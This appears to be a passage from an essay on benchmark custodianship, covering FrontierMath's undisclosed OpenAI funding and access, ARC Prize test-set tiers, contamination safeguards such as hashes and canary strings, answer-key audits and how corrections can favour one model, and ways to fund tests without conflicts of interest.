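- *Custodian and tested developer*: the company can tune its model to the test and choose which scores to publish. Apodex is in this position, since it enters its own AI system in its own benchmark.
- *Custodian and auditor*: the organisation has to report its own mistakes.
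- *Auditor and tested developer*: the company has a reason to look hardest for errors that cost its own model points.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

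Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, but only received permission around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI used FrontierMath to demonstrate o3 and claimed a score of about 25%.

A contractor for Epoch AI, writing under the name Meemi, criticised the arrangement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems or use shared online editors. The contractors did not know that an AI company had access to the problems.

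Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that this had been a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. It later clarified that the contract allowed it to tell every contributor this much, so the contract does not explain why many were told nothing about the funding.

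Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Some readers wanted the promise in writing, but one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether the company kept it. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many small experimental models on it and keeping the changes that help. This seems the stronger objection, because a promise not to train doesn't cover that use.

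Besiroglu's defence was that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. They do when they want to know how good their own models are, but less so when they want to announce a record.

Epoch AI could not check OpenAI's score on the withheld problems at first because it had not finished preparing them. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. The only evidence for the 25% was therefore OpenAI's own measurement, on problems it owned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* later noted that OpenAI's results might differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI had used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's runs used a 180-problem version, while Epoch AI's used 290 problems.

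### What the withheld problems can show

OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the original set and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but this gap is not statistically significant. When scores are near 50%, the gap between groups of these sizes has to exceed about 15 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. In Tier 4, with groups of 28 and 20, it has to exceed about 29 points. A leak that raised scores by 10 points would usually go undetected.

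Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it did not, and concludes that there was no evidence of overfitting. But if both groups were equally hard, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The withheld problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could miss a leak. A better check would compare this gap with the gap for other developers' models, since those companies have neither group.

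Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing the problems into the ChatGPT website because the automated connection kept timing out. All 48 problem statements therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, including the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from the company, so only the solutions to those 20 remained withheld.

### New terms for the open problems

Epoch AI changed the arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems. It is the sole owner and developed the benchmark with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. No company has exclusive rights, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers, which helps pay for the benchmark. As of July 2026, Epoch AI said OpenAI was the only buyer.

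These terms are clearly better, because Epoch AI can disclose who has access and a verifier doesn't contain the solution to an open problem. But a developer with a verifier can use it to guide a search or train a model. Although every developer is offered the same terms, so far only OpenAI has bought that advantage. Epoch AI could reduce this problem by stating, next to each AI solution, whether the developer had the verifier.

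Epoch AI also keeps a public, dated log of changes to the benchmark. In March 2026, for example, it removed a problem after deciding that no solution would be publishable on its own. In June it stopped showing failed AI attempts on the website. This may keep partial ideas away from later models, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

### ARC Prize's three kinds of test set

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that measure how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar tasks. It divides the puzzles by how many people and companies can see them. Anyone can download the *public* tasks. The foundation uses the *semi-private* tasks to test commercial models and the *private* tasks to determine final scores in its competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private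 ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs models on its semi-private tasks through the providers' servers, so each provider receives every puzzle. *ARC Prize Verified* requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. The foundation therefore releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked, though the gap will also narrow if models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

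The private tasks never reach a developer's servers, because entrants submit their code to Kaggle, which runs it without an internet connection. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2026*, entrants must also publish the code before they receive their official private scores. Running the code offline keeps the tasks much safer, but it excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on servers outside Kaggle.

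Agreements not to retain data can conflict with a developer's safety monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a policy allowing it to keep all traffic on its newest models for 30 days to detect misuse and cyberattacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the policy would have let Anthropic retain the foundation's private test set. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic later launched an option that Anthropic says gives customers the same privacy as no retention.

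First Proof needs less long-term secrecy because it sets new problems for each round. The table compares the arrangements.

| Test | Who runs the model | Developers with advance access | What the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | Epoch AI, and sometimes OpenAI | OpenAI, for most problems | OpenAI keeps the problems it owns |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | ARC Prize Foundation, on the provider's servers | None | Nothing, by agreement |
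| ARC-AGI, private | ARC Prize Foundation, on Kaggle | None | Nothing, because the code runs offline |
| First Proof, second round | The organisers | None | Nothing from the contributors' trial runs, by agreement |

The ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from companies whose models it tests. In *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation welcomed five AI labs as sponsors and said an academic panel would audit the testing process. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and cannot delay results, and staff with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. The foundation's current policy gives the panel a more limited role, a high-level review that does not cover every result, so the public still has to trust the foundation for any particular score on the hidden tasks.

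### Technical safeguards and their limits

A custodian can prove that it has not changed a test set by using a *cryptographic hash*, which is a short fingerprint of a file. A common method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The custodian would proceed as follows:

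1. Put the problems, answers and grading program into one file, and add a long random number.
2. Publish the hash of this file before any testing begins.
3. Publish the file itself, including the random number, after retiring the set.
4. Let anyone compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the original one.

The random number protects short answers. Suppose the file contained only a whole number between one and a million. Without the random number, an outsider could compute the hash of every possible file in seconds and see which one matched.

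If the custodian makes a single hash of the whole set, it has to reveal every problem to prove that any one of them was included. Hashing each problem separately, with a different random number each time, lets it release one problem and prove that the problem was in the original set. But a hash can't show who saw the problems before the test or whether the answers are right.

First Proof encrypted its answers. Encryption protects a test set in storage but not during a test, because the model must be given a readable copy of each problem, and whoever runs the model can record that copy.

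A custodian can also add the same long random string, often called a *canary string*, to every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can give a model the first half of the string and ask it to continue. A model that produces the second half was almost certainly trained on a copy of the string. Failure to produce it is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the problems, because someone may have copied them without the string, and a model can memorize a solution without memorizing a string of random characters.

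A custodian can prevent the developer from recording the test by running the model on its own machines, but it needs a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI did something similar with DeepSeek-V3.2, running it through another company, Fireworks, for data security. Requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which makes the standard error of the score about 70% larger. Developers of closed models rarely hand over copies, so custodians usually have to rely on contracts.

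Finally, a custodian can keep a *reserve set*, a random part of the problems that it never uses for published scores. If a model does much better on the main set than on the reserve, the main set has probably leaked or developers have overfitted to it. FrontierMath's withheld problems serve this purpose only partly, since they count towards the published scores. A reserve also has to be large, since a custodian would need about 390 problems in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when scores are near 50%.

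Most of these safeguards protect answers, and open problems have no known answers. The custodian of a list of open problems mainly needs to show that it didn't change the list, the wording or the verifiers after seeing the results, and it can do that by publishing a hash beforehand.

### When the frozen answers are wrong

A frozen test set keeps any errors it had when it was frozen. In its November 2024 announcement, Epoch AI said that second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people were checking them. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original 350, about eight times the 2024 estimate.

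The two reviews may have counted errors differently, but the early reviewers probably missed many. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days, so a reviewer who doesn't repeat the whole calculation can easily accept a wrong answer.

A problem with a wrong answer key looks very hard because correct solutions are marked wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of different models from before the correction. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%), and Epoch AI expected further runs not to raise the total above 70%. Some of this apparent limit may have come from errors in the test rather than from the models.

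The wrong answers in the original key could still help detect contamination. A model that had trained on the original solutions might repeat one of those errors, which a model that worked the problem out itself would rarely make. Epoch AI could search its old runs for those errors.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work with OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI paid for at least part of the audit. If so, a developer funded the correction of a test used to evaluate its own models. There is no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, that the rankings stayed similar, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version. Epoch AI could still remove the doubt by publishing the audit's terms.

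Correcting a set makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected one. The two scores alone don't show how much of the 50-point difference comes from a better model and how much from a better answer key. Epoch AI later scored some older models on the corrected version, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

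The audit left 203 of the 350 problems unchanged, 172 in Tiers 1–3 and 31 in Tier 4. A custodian with saved results could also compare old and new models on these problems alone, without running the models again, provided that the testing conditions were the same. The unchanged problems might be easier than average, since a simpler calculation leaves less room for error, but every model would be graded on the same questions and answers.

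### How corrections can favour one model

Custodians often find errors when a strong model keeps giving an answer that disagrees with the key. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had saved. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI retested only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, using the corrected problem. The corrections raised scores only for OpenAI's models, five versions in all.

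Nothing suggests these corrections were wrong, but looking for errors in this way can make equally good models score differently. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Models A and B each solve 56 of the 80 sound problems. On the 20 faulty ones, each gives 14 correct answers, which are scored as wrong. Both models solve the same 10 of these faulty problems, and each solves 4 that the other doesn't.

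Both models score 56% but would score 70% with a correct key. The custodian looks only at A's answers and corrects the key wherever A's argument is convincing. This fixes the key for 14 problems, which raises A's score to 70% but B's only to 66%. Every correction is right, yet A now appears four points better than B.

Checking every problem, as Epoch AI did later that year, largely avoids this bias. If that would take too long, the custodian can collect disputed answers from all the models and remove the models' names before review. Reviewers also need to be careful with AI assistance, because a model that reviews the key may make the same mistake as a model under test and lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

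### A procedure for corrections

These cases suggest a procedure that keeps scores comparable while still allowing a custodian to fix mistakes:

1. Give each version a number that covers the problems, answers, grading program and testing conditions, and publish a hash of it. Epoch AI issued a new version number in November 2025 when it gave models ten times as many tokens, even though the problems hadn't changed.
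2. Accept error reports from anyone, including developers, but decide on them together at fixed dates. A developer then can't get a quick correction just before it launches a model.
3. Have reviewers decide each case without knowing which models gave which answers, and before anyone calculates the new scores.
4. Record every change in a public log with its date and reason. For a secret problem, the log can give an identification number and the type of fault without revealing the question.
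5. Score the old models again. Saved answers are enough if only the key or grading program was wrong. If the statement was wrong, every model needs a new attempt, including those with low scores. If a developer has withdrawn a model, its score should stay with the old version.
6. Keep the old version and its scores available, so that others can see what the corrections changed.
7. Retire problems on a stated date once someone has solved them or their answers have become public. Earlier scores remain valid for the list as it stood before that date.

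Hiding who benefits from reviewers is harder when the dispute is about credit. Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label in September 2026 and applied it to several open problems that people and AI had already solved together. It also suggested counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories. The change probably describes the work more accurately, but it raises the number of AI successes under a rule that Epoch AI wrote after seeing the results. The log includes the date and the reason, so readers who disagree with the change can undo it.

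### Who could pay without gaining influence

One reader of the FrontierMath discussion used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, but OpenAI commissioned only 300 problems, so the true cost may have been lower. Testing costs extra. The ARC Prize Foundation allows up to $10,000 for each run on its semi-private tasks, so testing 20 models could cost up to $200,000. A custodian also needs money for audits years after the launch, when a new benchmark would attract more attention.

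Philanthropic foundations could afford this. Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI about $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, more than ten times the highest estimate of FrontierMath's cost. In March 2025 it gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. A foundation doesn't compete on the test, but a custodian that depends on one large donor may hesitate to publish something the donor dislikes.

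Developers could also pay for individual tests. xAI compensated Epoch AI for testing Grok 4 and provided computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. The payment did not lead to a favorable result in this case, but payments could still affect which models a custodian chooses to test.

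A shared fund would probably be the best way to use developers' money. Several companies would pay several years' contributions in advance, so that none could threaten to withdraw funding after a bad score. The custodian would own the problems, and a board without members from those companies would decide how to spend the money. As at the ARC Prize Foundation, contributors would have no access to hidden problems and no power to delay results. The custodian should show problem authors these terms before they start work, because some mathematicians may not want to write problems for an AI company.
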